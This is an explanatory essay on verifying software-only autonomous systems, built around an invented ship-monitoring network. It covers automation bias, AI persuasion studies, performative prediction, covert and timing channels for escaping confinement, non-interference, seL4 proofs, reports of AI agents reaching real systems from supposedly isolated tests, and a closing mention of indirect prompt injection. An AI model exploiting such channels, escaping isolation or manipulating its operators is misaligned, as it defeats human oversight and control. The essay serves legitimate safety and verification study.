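# Verifying autonomous systems that have no physical body

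## What is a non-embodied autonomous system, and what does it mean to verify one?

An autonomous system receives a goal and decides, with little human intervention, how to reach it. The familiar ones, such as driverless cars, planetary rovers and underwater vehicles, have bodies. Non-embodied systems consist only of software and data. They have no physical sensors of their own and no actuators (the motors, valves and grippers that a machine uses to move or change matter). Examples include a program that trades shares within milliseconds and an intelligence network, which is a set of connected programs that collect reports, combine them and issue assessments or alerts.

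Verification means establishing whether a system meets its stated requirements. Engineers who work on robots and vehicles developed many of the methods for verifying autonomous systems. It is unclear how far these methods apply to systems with no physical body, partly because researchers have not agreed on whether software alone can be autonomous.

### Automated, adaptive and autonomous

Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) write in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* that there is no universal agreement on what autonomy is. Their paper gives the consensus view of a working group at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). They find some agreement on three characteristics: the system makes independent decisions to accomplish goals, people intervene little, and the surroundings are complex and unpredictable. The list does not include intelligence.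 A robot in an assembly plant may work alone and even cleverly, but they call it automated rather than autonomous because its surroundings are so tightly controlled that engineers can predict every decision it will make.

The Defense Science Board (2016), which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, instead distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by the rules that govern them. A system is automated if it is governed by prescriptive rules that permit no deviation. An autonomous system must be able to put together different courses of action and choose among them, using its information about the world, itself and the situation. The board adds that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, so it sometimes prefers to speak of autonomous capabilities.

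Dennis and Fisher, in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, place adaptive systems between automatic and autonomous ones. A legged robot that walks in a straight line and shortens its steps on ice is adaptive. They would call it autonomous only if it could also leave that line to examine an object of interest. They admit that the boundary is often hard to draw, particularly if the definition should not depend on how the system works inside.

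### Whether software alone counts

None of those definitions requires a body, and other widely used ones don't either. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals independently of external control. The University of York's *SACE*, a guide to safety assurance, defines autonomous systems by their capability to take decisions free from direct human control. Software can meet both definitions. It is less clear whether software meets the definition that Robotistry, a wiki on verifying autonomous systems, takes from the British standard BS 8611, in which the system performs its tasks "based on current state, knowledge and sensing". Software meets that definition only if sensing includes receiving a data feed and isn't limited to devices such as cameras and radar.

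Some roboticists reserve the word "autonomy" for physical robots that reason about their actions from measurements they take on the spot. They classify problem-solving that needs no contact with the physical world as artificial intelligence. This definition gives verifiers a well-bounded subject, but it also groups a program that commits a bank's money without human approval with one that solves crosswords. That is a poor grouping for deciding what needs checking.

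The Defense Science Board counted both software and machines as autonomous systems but named them separately. Systems with "autonomy at rest" operate in software and include planning and expert advisory systems. Systems with "autonomy in motion", such as robots and vehicles, are present in the physical world. The board gave Amazon as an example of a business that uses both, with autonomy at rest in its recommendation engine and autonomy in motion in its book-packaging line. One future capability it imagined was a computing engine that looks for signs of weapons proliferation and chooses which databases to search, which comes close to an intelligence network.

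Nine years later, the Department of Defense, which the board advises, set a narrower scope for its own testers. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that act "physically in the real world in some way" and excludes "business systems and human decision aids that do not physically act". The department says it chose this scope to serve the intended readers and keep the document short. It does not claim that software cannot be autonomous, and its definition of autonomy (someone delegates a task to an agent or machine that can operate without external control) also fits software.

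The exclusion could still leave a gap in testing. The department refers readers to a companion guidebook on AI-enabled systems for testing AI itself. It says testers judge an AI component mainly by measures of performance, and an autonomous system by its effectiveness in a mission. A software-only system tested only under the AI guidebook could therefore get a thorough component test but no test of whether it helps the people who use it. This is an inference from the scopes of the two guidebooks, not a documented failure.

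Leahy and colleagues include non-embodied systems, but only in passing. They name high-frequency trading as a non-embodied agent that, like a driverless car or a healthcare robot, will have legal, ethical and social responsibilities. Dennis and Fisher recognise "a whole class of purely software applications that have autonomy at their heart", but leave that class out of their survey of applications. This is fairly typical. Few of these authors deny that such systems exist, but most write about robots.

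### The IEEE guide and its "may"

The same hesitation appears in P2817, the IEEE's draft *Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems*. The guide is meant to let users build a verification process that suits their system and resources, and that covers the system from its lowest-level components to the parts that learn or decide, including training data. Its entry in the AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue of standards, reproduces a statement of purpose dated 2022. According to that statement, the guidelines are intended to include robots and "immobots", singly and in groups, and "may also be applicable" to systems that do not "directly interact" with the world around them, such as intelligence networks.

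The two verbs differ in strength. The drafters meant to cover robots and immobots, but they only left open the possibility of covering intelligence networks. Much also depends on the word "directly", since an intelligence network takes in reports about the world and people act on its output.

Leahy and colleagues trace the difficulty of verifying autonomous systems to uncertainty and context. Designers cannot model circumstances they have not thought of, and the right behaviour depends on legal, social and ethical surroundings as well as physical ones. Both problems can arise without a body, so there is some reason to expect non-embodied systems to be hard to verify too. Whether the remedies roboticists have found for these problems also work for non-embodied systems is a separate question.

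The word "immobot" goes back at least to Williams and Nayak (1996). Their paper, *Immobile Robots AI in the New Millennium*, used it for large, sensor-rich systems that regulate themselves, such as building energy systems, chemical plant controls, power grids, satellite constellations and space probes. *Immobots Take Control* (2002), the Kurzweil Library's digest of a magazine article, gave space probes, copiers and cars as examples. People who verify robots have since used the word more literally, for a robot that cannot change its place but can change its surroundings, such as a smart house. A car is an immobot in the 2002 usage but not in this literal one. All of these examples have physical parts that they sense or control, so none of these uses covers pure software, such as a network that only handles reports.

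In *IEEE guide for verification of autonomous systems*, a conference paper accepted in April, Arab, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) expected the guide to be published within the year. In late June, Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Verification of Autonomous Systems* that the draft was nearing completion after six years. The guide, P2817, is not among the new standards that IEEE SA (2026), the institute's standards association, lists as approved by its board on 4 June, 20 July and 17 September. IEEE SA's *NesCom recommendations* (2025), from the committee that reviews project authorisations, proposed extending the guide's authorisation only to 31 December 2026.

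It is also unclear whether the sentence on intelligence networks has survived. The project's official page, IEEE SA's *IEEE Draft Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems*, has a newer description that mentions neither immobots nor intelligence networks. It covers autonomous systems in general, which operate in "complex, dynamic environments" and make decisions at runtime. It also adds runtime assurance, which the 2022 text lacks. In this design, a monitor switches to a simpler, trusted fallback before the main system leaves its safe states. The drafters may have dropped the sentence, or they may now think "autonomous systems" covers the case, but a short description can also omit what the full document keeps. The published text will show whether the sentence remains.

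### A network that watches ships

An invented example makes the remaining terms easier to define. A coastal state sets up a network to detect ships that hide where they have been. The network has three sources. Satellite detections give a ship's position and the time, but not its name. Transponder reports give the name, position and course that the ship itself broadcasts. Port documents give the voyage and cargo that the ship's agent declared. The satellites, transponders and ports belong to others, and the network receives only their data.

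A fusion node, a program that matches records from different sources, decides which detections, broadcasts and documents concern the same ship and joins them into one track. An alerting agent reads the tracks. Its goal is to bring suspicious ships to a human analyst's attention without flooding her with alerts. It works out for itself which ships to follow closely, which documents to look up next, and when the evidence is strong enough for an alert. If it only raised an alert whenever a transponder had been silent for six hours, the network would be automated rather than autonomous. The analyst reads the alert and decides whether to telephone the coastguard.

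As described, this is an *advisory system*: its only output is information for people or other programs. A *digitally acting system* changes the state of other software, for instance by placing an order or calling a tool. Both count as systems at rest under the Defense Science Board's distinction, but the Board's ten recommended demonstration projects include an advisory system (agents that improve the warning signs of a cyber-attack) and a digitally acting one (an automated cyber response).

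If the ship-watching network could put a hold on a ship in a port's booking system, it would move from giving advice to taking action. PACT, a scale that Dennis and Fisher describe as common in aerospace, shows where that change occurs.

| PACT level | The ship-watching network at that level |
|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | The analyst compares the three sources herself |
| 1: advice only if requested | She asks for suspicious ships and gets a list |
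| 2: advice | The network sends alerts unprompted |
| 3: advice and, if authorised, action | It also proposes a hold, and places it if she authorises it |
| 4: action unless revoked | It chooses a hold and places it if she approves (4a) or unless she objects (4b) |
| 5: full autonomy | It places the hold and tells her (5a), or does everything alone (5b) |

The network is advisory up to level 2. From level 3 it is digitally acting, because the software can write to somebody else's records, even if a person has to approve each hold as a safeguard.

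The classification also depends on what one counts as part of the system. If a port program blocks a berth whenever an alert arrives, the network alone is still advisory, but the network and the port program together are not.

### What it means to verify the network

Verification starts from a *specification*, a requirement stated precisely enough to check. "Warn the analyst about ships that go dark" is too vague. A usable version might be "Whenever a satellite detects a ship inside the watched area, and no transponder report falls within five kilometres and thirty minutes of the detection, an alert reaches the analyst within one hour." Anyone can check this against a *trace*, the recorded sequence of the system's inputs, decisions and actions in one run.

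Formal verification uses mathematical logic to cover all of a system's traces, whereas testing checks only some of them. One form, *model checking*, automatically searches every reachable state of a system, or of a model of it, for violations. Dennis and Fisher apply formal verification to programs that choose actions based on encoded beliefs and goals. They explain that verification either shows that the system satisfies its specification or produces an example run that violates it.

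Suppose, for example, that the alerting agent waits forty minutes for late transponder reports before it sends an alert, and restarts the wait whenever the same ship is detected again. A ship that the satellites detect every half hour then never causes an alert. A test with a single detection passes, but a model checker that allows for repeated detections finds the fault and returns the failing run. As Leahy and colleagues point out, though, a result from checking a model applies to the real network only to the extent that the model keeps the features that matter to the specification.

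A *runtime monitor* is a separate program that checks a trace as the system produces it and reports or blocks violations. It could catch the same fault while the system is in use, after the hour had passed without an alert.

Every such result depends on *environment assumptions*, which are statements about things outside the system. For the ship-watching network, these would include that the satellites' clocks are accurate, that reports arrive within a certain delay, and that ships broadcast their true names. A verifier proves that the system meets its specification if the assumptions hold. If a smuggler leaves the transponder on and broadcasts another ship's name, the network raises no alert but still meets its specification, because the assumption about names was false. The *operating domain* is the set of conditions for which engineers designed the system and verified that it works. Car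 makers list roads, weather and times of day, and the network's engineers would list the sea area, the three feeds, their usual delays and the number of ships per day.

Leahy and colleagues describe how engineers break down a high-level safety target, such as fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight motorway driving, into reliability requirements for the sensors, actuators and control system. A car maker chooses its sensors and can require them to meet a given level of reliability. The ship-watching network has no body and no sensors of its own, so a requirement like this becomes an assumption about somebody else's satellite, which the network's operators may have no way to enforce.

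*Validation* means checking whether the requirements, and the system built to them, serve their intended purpose. The IEEE's verification and validation standard (2024) draws the same distinction, with verification as conformance to requirements and validation as satisfaction of intended use and user needs. The ship-watching network could pass verification but fail validation. Many small fishing boats carry no transponder, so a network that meets the specification above might produce four hundred correct alerts a day, and an analyst who gets that many stops reading them.

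A *safety case* uses such results as evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The University of York's *Body of Knowledge definitions* describe assurance as justified confidence in a property, and an argument as a series of claims intended to establish a conclusion. A model-checking result supports one such claim, for instance that no unmatched detection goes unreported. Claims that the feeds are as punctual as the proof assumes, or that the analyst understands what an alert does and doesn't mean, need other evidence. Leahy and colleagues seem to have moved towards the view that verification is only one part of establishing confidence in an autonomous system. In 2024 they called it the process for doing so, while the abstract of the journal version, *Open-world verification* (2026), calls it "a key process".

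## Does having no actuators make a system safe?

A common argument for worrying less about software is that a system must act on the world to do harm, so a system without actuators cannot do harm. If that were right, a false alert from the ship-watching network would be a nuisance, like a bad search result, and verifying the network would have little to do with safety.

We can grant the first premise for now, because whether a program really has no other way to act is a separate problem. Even then, the argument works only if "act on the world" changes meaning halfway through. If the phrase means moving matter directly, a system without actuators can't do it, but a lot of harm happens without that. If it means causing a change by any means, the second premise is plausible, but the lack of actuators no longer shows that the system doesn't act.

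IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a standard that covers non-physical systems as well as vehicles and care robots, counts psychological, economic and reputational harm alongside physical harm. Its examples of software failures are a wrong diagnosis and a mistaken credit recommendation that leads to someone being refused a loan. In both cases the software moves nothing, and the harm occurs when a doctor or lender acts on its output.

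### People who follow the output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead the analyst monitoring ships to send the coastguard after an innocent trawler because it appeared in an alert (an error of commission), or to ignore an unusual track because there was no alert (an error of omission).

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured errors of commission among 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. All ten suggestions in the first set were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. In the second set, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong.

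| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is large, but it doesn't predict what happens in a clinic. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. The table also compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap may be there because correct suggestions helped.

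A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does have that baseline, because nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 ratings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 with or without AI. So wrong advice can make people less accurate than they would have been alone, although experience may protect them more than the mammography results suggest.

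Training does not seem to fully protect people from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Every participant had taken the course, so we can't tell from this trial whether they would have done even worse without it.

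*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the analyst's job. In it, 236 West Point cadets had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials where the advice was right. When it was wrong, the chance of following it, estimated with a statistical model, was about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the paper doesn't claim to have proved the cause.

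The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. About half of the trials carried correct advice, so if the 45% is a share of all trials, participants rejected nearly nine in ten correct suggestions, which would be a strange result.

 The count probably includes people who already had the right answer and simply kept it.

Proving that a system's output is correct may not prevent harm, because people can reject that output. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, their combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

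The experiment did not test errors of omission, which matter more for a network that is silent most of the time. Better software may not help either, because an analyst who has seen many accurate alerts has little reason to check the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies.

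The advice described so far was mostly a bare suggestion, but software that writes text can also argue for its advice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI's toughest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to an unrelated chat, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

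The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. When limited to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accuracy mattered much less. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up.

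The AI also increased donations in the last experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

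The participants were paid volunteers in long chats with software instructed to persuade them. A network that sends short alerts is more like the slowed-down AI. But the fading is little help to an analyst who has to decide within minutes, and she may be no better than the volunteers at spotting a false claim in a long, fluent alert.

### Programs that consume the output

Suppose, as before, that the port's booking system refuses a berth to any ship with an open alert. A refused ship waits at anchor offshore. The satellites keep detecting it, and the alerting agent treats lingering near the coast as suspicious, so the alert stays open and the booking system keeps refusing the ship a berth.

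The network is now part of a control loop, in which its output affects its later input. The engineers verified it on the assumption that its environment included an analyst who would read each alert before anything happened. That assumption no longer holds, although nobody changed the network's code and both programs may meet their specifications. Leahy and colleagues list systems that change their own environment among the sources of uncertainty in verification. Here the network does so through somebody else's program, which the network's engineers may not know exists.

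The same thing can happen to a system designed not to act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that only answers questions, and warns that a user could turn it into an agent, even by accident. The user writes a program that asks the AI what an agent would do to reach some goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. Together, the program and the AI pursue the goal, even though the AI still only answers questions.

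A person can do the job of the connecting program. If the coastguard's procedures require a launch for every alert, the officer on duty delays the launch but doesn't judge whether it is needed. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a fault of the organisation rather than automation bias, since the officer is following the rules.

Establishing that such loops are possible requires no experiment. Engineers can investigate whether one exists by examining how people have connected the systems. But the answer can change after verification, because anyone who receives an alert can forward it to another program.

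### Predictions that change what they predict

Harm can also come from a forecast that everyone uses sensibly. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives a real case, in which estimates from the property company Zillow affect what houses sell for.

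Ordinary machine learning chooses a model's settings θ to minimise its average error on data from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source with D(θ), the data that arise once people use the model. The goal is then to minimise the *performative risk*, PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where ℓ measures the error on a case Z drawn from D(θ). Changing θ can therefore change both the model's predictions and the data used to test them.

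Suppose the ship-watching network sends a weekly alert that forecasts how many ships will go dark in the northern of two channels. Before the alerts began, 48 ships a week went dark there and 16 in the southern channel. The coastguard sends patrols north in proportion to the forecast and has none to spare for the south. Smugglers notice, and one ship moves south for every two in the forecast. The network updates its forecast each week to match the latest northern count.

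| Week | Forecast for the north | Ships dark in the north | Ships dark in the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 24 | 40 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | 28 |
| 3 | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| 4 | 30 | 33 | 31 |
| Eventually | 32 | 32 | 32 |

The first forecast matched the historical data perfectly but was twice the actual number. Later forecasts settle at 32, because 48 minus half of 32 is 32. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*, meaning that retraining the model on the data it brings about produces the same model. They prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Otherwise, retraining can fail to converge. For example, if one smuggler moved for every ship in the forecast, the forecasts would alternate between 48 and 0 forever.

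At the stable point the forecast is exactly right, but 64 ships still go dark every week. The two channels are now equally busy, so the forecast no longer helps the coastguard choose between them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that predictions can match the outcomes they help produce and still explain none of the variation in them. A test of accuracy alone would pass the network at the stable point, even though it had become useless.

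Forecasts can also shift outcomes towards what they predict. Suppose half the ships are high-risk, with a 70% chance of switching off their transponders, and half are low-risk, with a 30% chance. Captains who learn they have a high score expect a search and become more likely to switch off, while those with low scores become less likely to. For every ten points a forecast is above or below 50%, the true chance moves one point in the same direction. Forecasts of 72.2% and 27.8% would then match the true chances they produce. But forecasts of 75% and 25% have the lowest average squared error, even though they produce true chances of 72.5% and 27.5%. Exaggerating the forecasts moves the true chances further from 50%, which makes the captains' behaviour easier to predict and reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

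These figures come from putting numbers into a coin-flip example by Perdomo and colleagues. They matter for writing specifications because a harmless-sounding requirement to minimise forecast error in use favours a network that influences ships over one that only describes them.

Ships may also adapt to the alert rule itself. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) puts adversarial attacks, in which someone changes an input as little as possible to get a different output, in the same category. A slow ship that switches its transponder on for a moment every twenty minutes would never trigger the alert specified earlier, because every satellite detection would have a transponder report close enough in place and time. Data from before the alerts began would contain few ships that behave like this, so tests on that data would be a poor measure of how well the network catches them.

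### The case for systems that only answer

Removing a system's ability to act may still be useful. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed AI "oracles", which only answer questions, as a way to lower the risk from very capable AI. Bengio and colleagues describe their proposal, Scientist AI, as similar. One part would generate theories that explain observations, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

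The Scientist AI proposal argues that dangerous agency depends on three things: affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. It claims that removing any one of them would reduce most kinds of loss-of-control risk. Scientist AI would have no goals and very few affordances.

Bengio and colleagues make a more careful case for safety than the argument from actuators. They say that even an AI confined to an isolated computer has some affordances, because it can influence its operators. Their example of someone with no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot act on the world however intelligent they are. For safety, their design relies mainly on restricting the AI's choice of output. Each question would have one correct probability, given the theories and the data, so the AI could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader.

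The alerting agent in the ship-watching network has much more freedom to act, since it pursues a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. It has no actuators, but it also lacks the features that Bengio and colleagues rely on for safety.

They also suggest that the AI could avoid performative prediction by making its forecasts for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect, so that it gains nothing by influencing events. These forecasts would be somewhat less accurate about the actual world. In the example of the two channels, the AI would forecast 48 ships in the north every week. That is useful to a coastguard deciding whether to patrol at all, but it is the wrong number for planning next week's patrols, because smugglers will have reacted by then.

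The proposal as a whole has two limits. First, it is a research plan, and its authors expect any real system only to approximate the correct probabilities, with firm guarantees only in the limit of unlimited computing power. Second, it is aimed at AI that escapes human control, whereas the radiologists in the mammography experiment followed the mistakes of a supposed AI that had no goals and no ability to plan.

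### Fewer hazards and more time

Having no actuators does make a system safer in some ways. The system cannot itself crush, burn or collide with anyone, so engineers can rule out those hazards unless somebody connects its output to a machine. Its output also does no harm until a person or program uses it, or until the people it describes react to it. The harm is therefore usually slower than a collision, which gives someone a chance to prevent it.

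The time available depends on the surrounding organisation. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that the US military used its Maven Smart System in the war against Iran to get targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The port's booking system would leave no time. Slow harm can also be hard to notice. When smugglers drift to the southern channel over several weeks, there is no accident to investigate.

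Time helps people only if they can tell that the output is wrong. The radiologists could at least look at the mammogram. The analyst needs source data to check an alert against, such as the original satellite image and the raw transponder reports.

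## How can one show that a system has no other way to act?

The argument about actuators rested on the assumption that the ship-watching network can only send alerts. Somebody has to verify that assumption, which depends on how the network's programs, the computers they run on and the connections around them fit together. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents had reached real systems from tests the companies believed were isolated.

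To find out what a robot can do, an engineer starts with a list of its motors. No such list exists for a program, which affects other things by sending signals they read. Many parts of a computer can carry a signal even though nobody designed them to.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs a program written by somebody he doesn't trust. The customer wants to be sure that the program can't pass information to anyone else. Lampson called this the confinement problem. The analyst faces the same problem when she wants to show that the ship-watching network can do nothing except send her alerts.

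Lampson listed ways for a program to leak, and sorted them by the kind of channel they use:

- *Storage channels* are places that the program can write to and somebody else can read, such as a temporary file.
- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that have to exist, such as the bill for using the program. Its owner must see the bill, and the program could encode data in the amount.
- *Covert channels* are things that nobody meant to carry information. A program can alternate between heavy and light computing, for example, while another program on the same machine observes how the system's performance changes.

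Some ways to act are hard to spot. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. A program that can only read the file can therefore send ones and zeros to a second program by opening and closing it, because the second program can test whether the file is free. Noise doesn't prevent this. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can get a message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, however small the program's effect on the system.

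The simplest remedy is to forbid the program to call any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, because even reading a file involves the operating system. He proposed instead to trust the operating system and confine every untrusted program that the confined program calls. The trusted part must then block every channel, and he doubted that anyone could rigorously find all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity.

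He also noticed that people can detect a program doing its job badly from its wrong outputs, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. So years of accurate alerts would be almost no help in judging whether the ship-watching network is confined.

### Comparing two runs

To prove confinement, we need an exact statement of it. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) supplied one, called non-interference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. The users can be programs as well as people.

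In symbols, let w be a sequence of commands, each paired with the user who gave it, and let wᵤ be what user u sees after the system has carried out w. Let P_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with group G′ if

wᵤ = P_G(w)ᵤ for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

Suppose G contains only the alerting agent and G′ only the port's booking system. We delete the agent's actions, replay the rest, and check that the booking system receives exactly the same data. If the booking system reads alerts directly and blocks berths, the check fails, but only if the engineers included that connection in their model.

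If the analyst reads an alert and then places a hold herself, the check passes because her command is part of w and deleting the agent's commands leaves hers in place. Non-interference therefore rules out routes that bypass the analyst, but it doesn't limit the agent's influence through her, which can also do harm. Goguen and Meseguer also assumed that their model recorded everything the system shows its users. They acknowledged that users can learn things in other ways but did not try to describe those.

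Non-interference differs from the specifications described so far because no single trace can show whether a system satisfies it. Suppose the network is allowed to request one forecast an hour from an outside weather service, but must not reveal which ships it has flagged as suspicious. It requests a forecast for the northern channel unless it has flagged a ship in the southern one.

| | What the network has found | What the weather service sees at 10:00 |
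|---|---|---|
| Run A | Nothing suspicious | A request for the northern forecast |
| Run B | A suspicious ship in the south | A request for the southern forecast |

Each run contains one permitted request, so only comparing the runs shows that the weather service, or anyone who can read its records, can tell when the network suspects a ship in the south. A trace that leaks information in one system can be acceptable in another. Run B, for example, would be harmless in a network that requested the southern forecast every hour, whatever it had found.

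*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) generalizes this distinction. It treats a system as the set T of all its possible traces. An ordinary specification is a set P of acceptable traces, and the system meets it if every trace in T is also in P. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is one such specification, and a single trace can prove that a system violates it. A *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems, so checking it means judging T as a whole. In the paper's version of non-interference, every trace t in T needs a partner t′ in T that has no secret inputs but the same public events. Run B has no such partner, because the network never requests the southern forecast unless it has found something.

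A tester can look for leaks by running the network twice with the same public inputs and different secret ones, then comparing what outsiders see. A difference proves a leak, but no finite number of matching pairs proves that there is none. Many model checkers can't check for leaks without changes, because the usual temporal logics (languages for stating what must happen over time) describe one path at a time, as *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) explains. Clarkson and Schneider showed how to verify one class of hyperproperties with standard proof techniques, but they had no complete method for all hyperproperties.

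Clarkson and Schneider also show that programmers can break a hyperproperty by making a design more definite. An ordinary specification still holds after such a change, since the finished program has only some of the behaviours that the design allowed. But suppose the design lets the network ask for either forecast at any time, so its requests needn't reveal anything. If a programmer makes the network always ask about the channel with the suspicious ship, the program still follows the design, but its requests now reveal which channel the ship is in.

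### What the seL4 proofs establish

The best-known attempt to prove isolation in working software concerns seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. A single fault in a kernel can undo any isolation between programs. According to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), the kernel has roughly 10,000 lines of code, whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. Its small size made the proofs feasible.

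*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the proofs fit together. One shows that the kernel's code matches its specification, and others show that the specification has security properties such as non-interference. Together they establish that the code has those properties too. The following table, based on the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, lists the main results and what they would mean if the alerting agent ran on seL4.

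| Proved property | What it establishes | Consequence for the alerting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The kernel's C code does what its specification states and nothing more | The agent can't exploit a coding error in the verified part of the kernel |
| Integrity | No program changes data without authorisation | It can't alter another program's records |
| Availability | No program interferes with another's access to resources | It can't starve the analyst's display of memory |
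| Confidentiality | No program learns from another without authorisation | It can't signal secretly to a program that has an internet connection |

For some types of processor, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a block of memory or a communication channel, only if it holds a *capability*, a token that grants access to that one object. Engineers could give the alerting agent a capability for a channel to the display program and none for the internet connection. The proofs don't cover whether the engineers chose the right permissions, so if someone wrongly gives the agent access to the internet, a correct kernel will allow it. The seL4 Foundation also notes that confidentiality holds between scheduling domains, the groups of programs that take turns on the processor, but not necessarily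 between two programs in the same domain.

Heiser reports that the first proof of seL4's functional correctness took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, not counting work on reusable tools. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, puts the total at about 25 person-years when design, documentation and programming are included. Heiser adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. Proving a whole intelligence network would therefore take a great deal of work. Proving the kernel and using it to confine unproved programs is more realistic.

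The proofs still assume that some parts of the system are correct. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the hardware, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on Arm processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the handling of the processor's caches. Devices that access memory without going through the processor must be absent or behave properly. The confidentiality proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels, in which a program signals by how long something takes. Heiser adds that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. Large language models usually run on many processors, with graphics chips that access memory directly, so the existing proofs don't apply to those machines.

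In 1975 Lipner considered closing timing channels by giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he was unsure this could work, because users can also judge time from outside the system. He concluded that closing covert channels seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance.

The defects found in seL4 since then suggest that the assumptions deserve as much attention as the proofs. Its developers report no functional-correctness defect in verified code since they completed that proof in 2009. But the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a critical fault in cache handling, which the proofs assume to be correct. The fault let a program with enough permissions crash the whole system, even in some verified versions. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the next release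 followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover, and the AI company Anthropic had reported several of the problems fixed in that release.

### Labels for language-model agents

A confined program may still need to use tools, so its designers have to decide which uses to allow. This is particularly hard if the program is an agent built on a language model, because the model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a document that the agent will read. Microsoft advises designers to assume that an agent can do by mistake, or for an attacker, anything it can do for its user.

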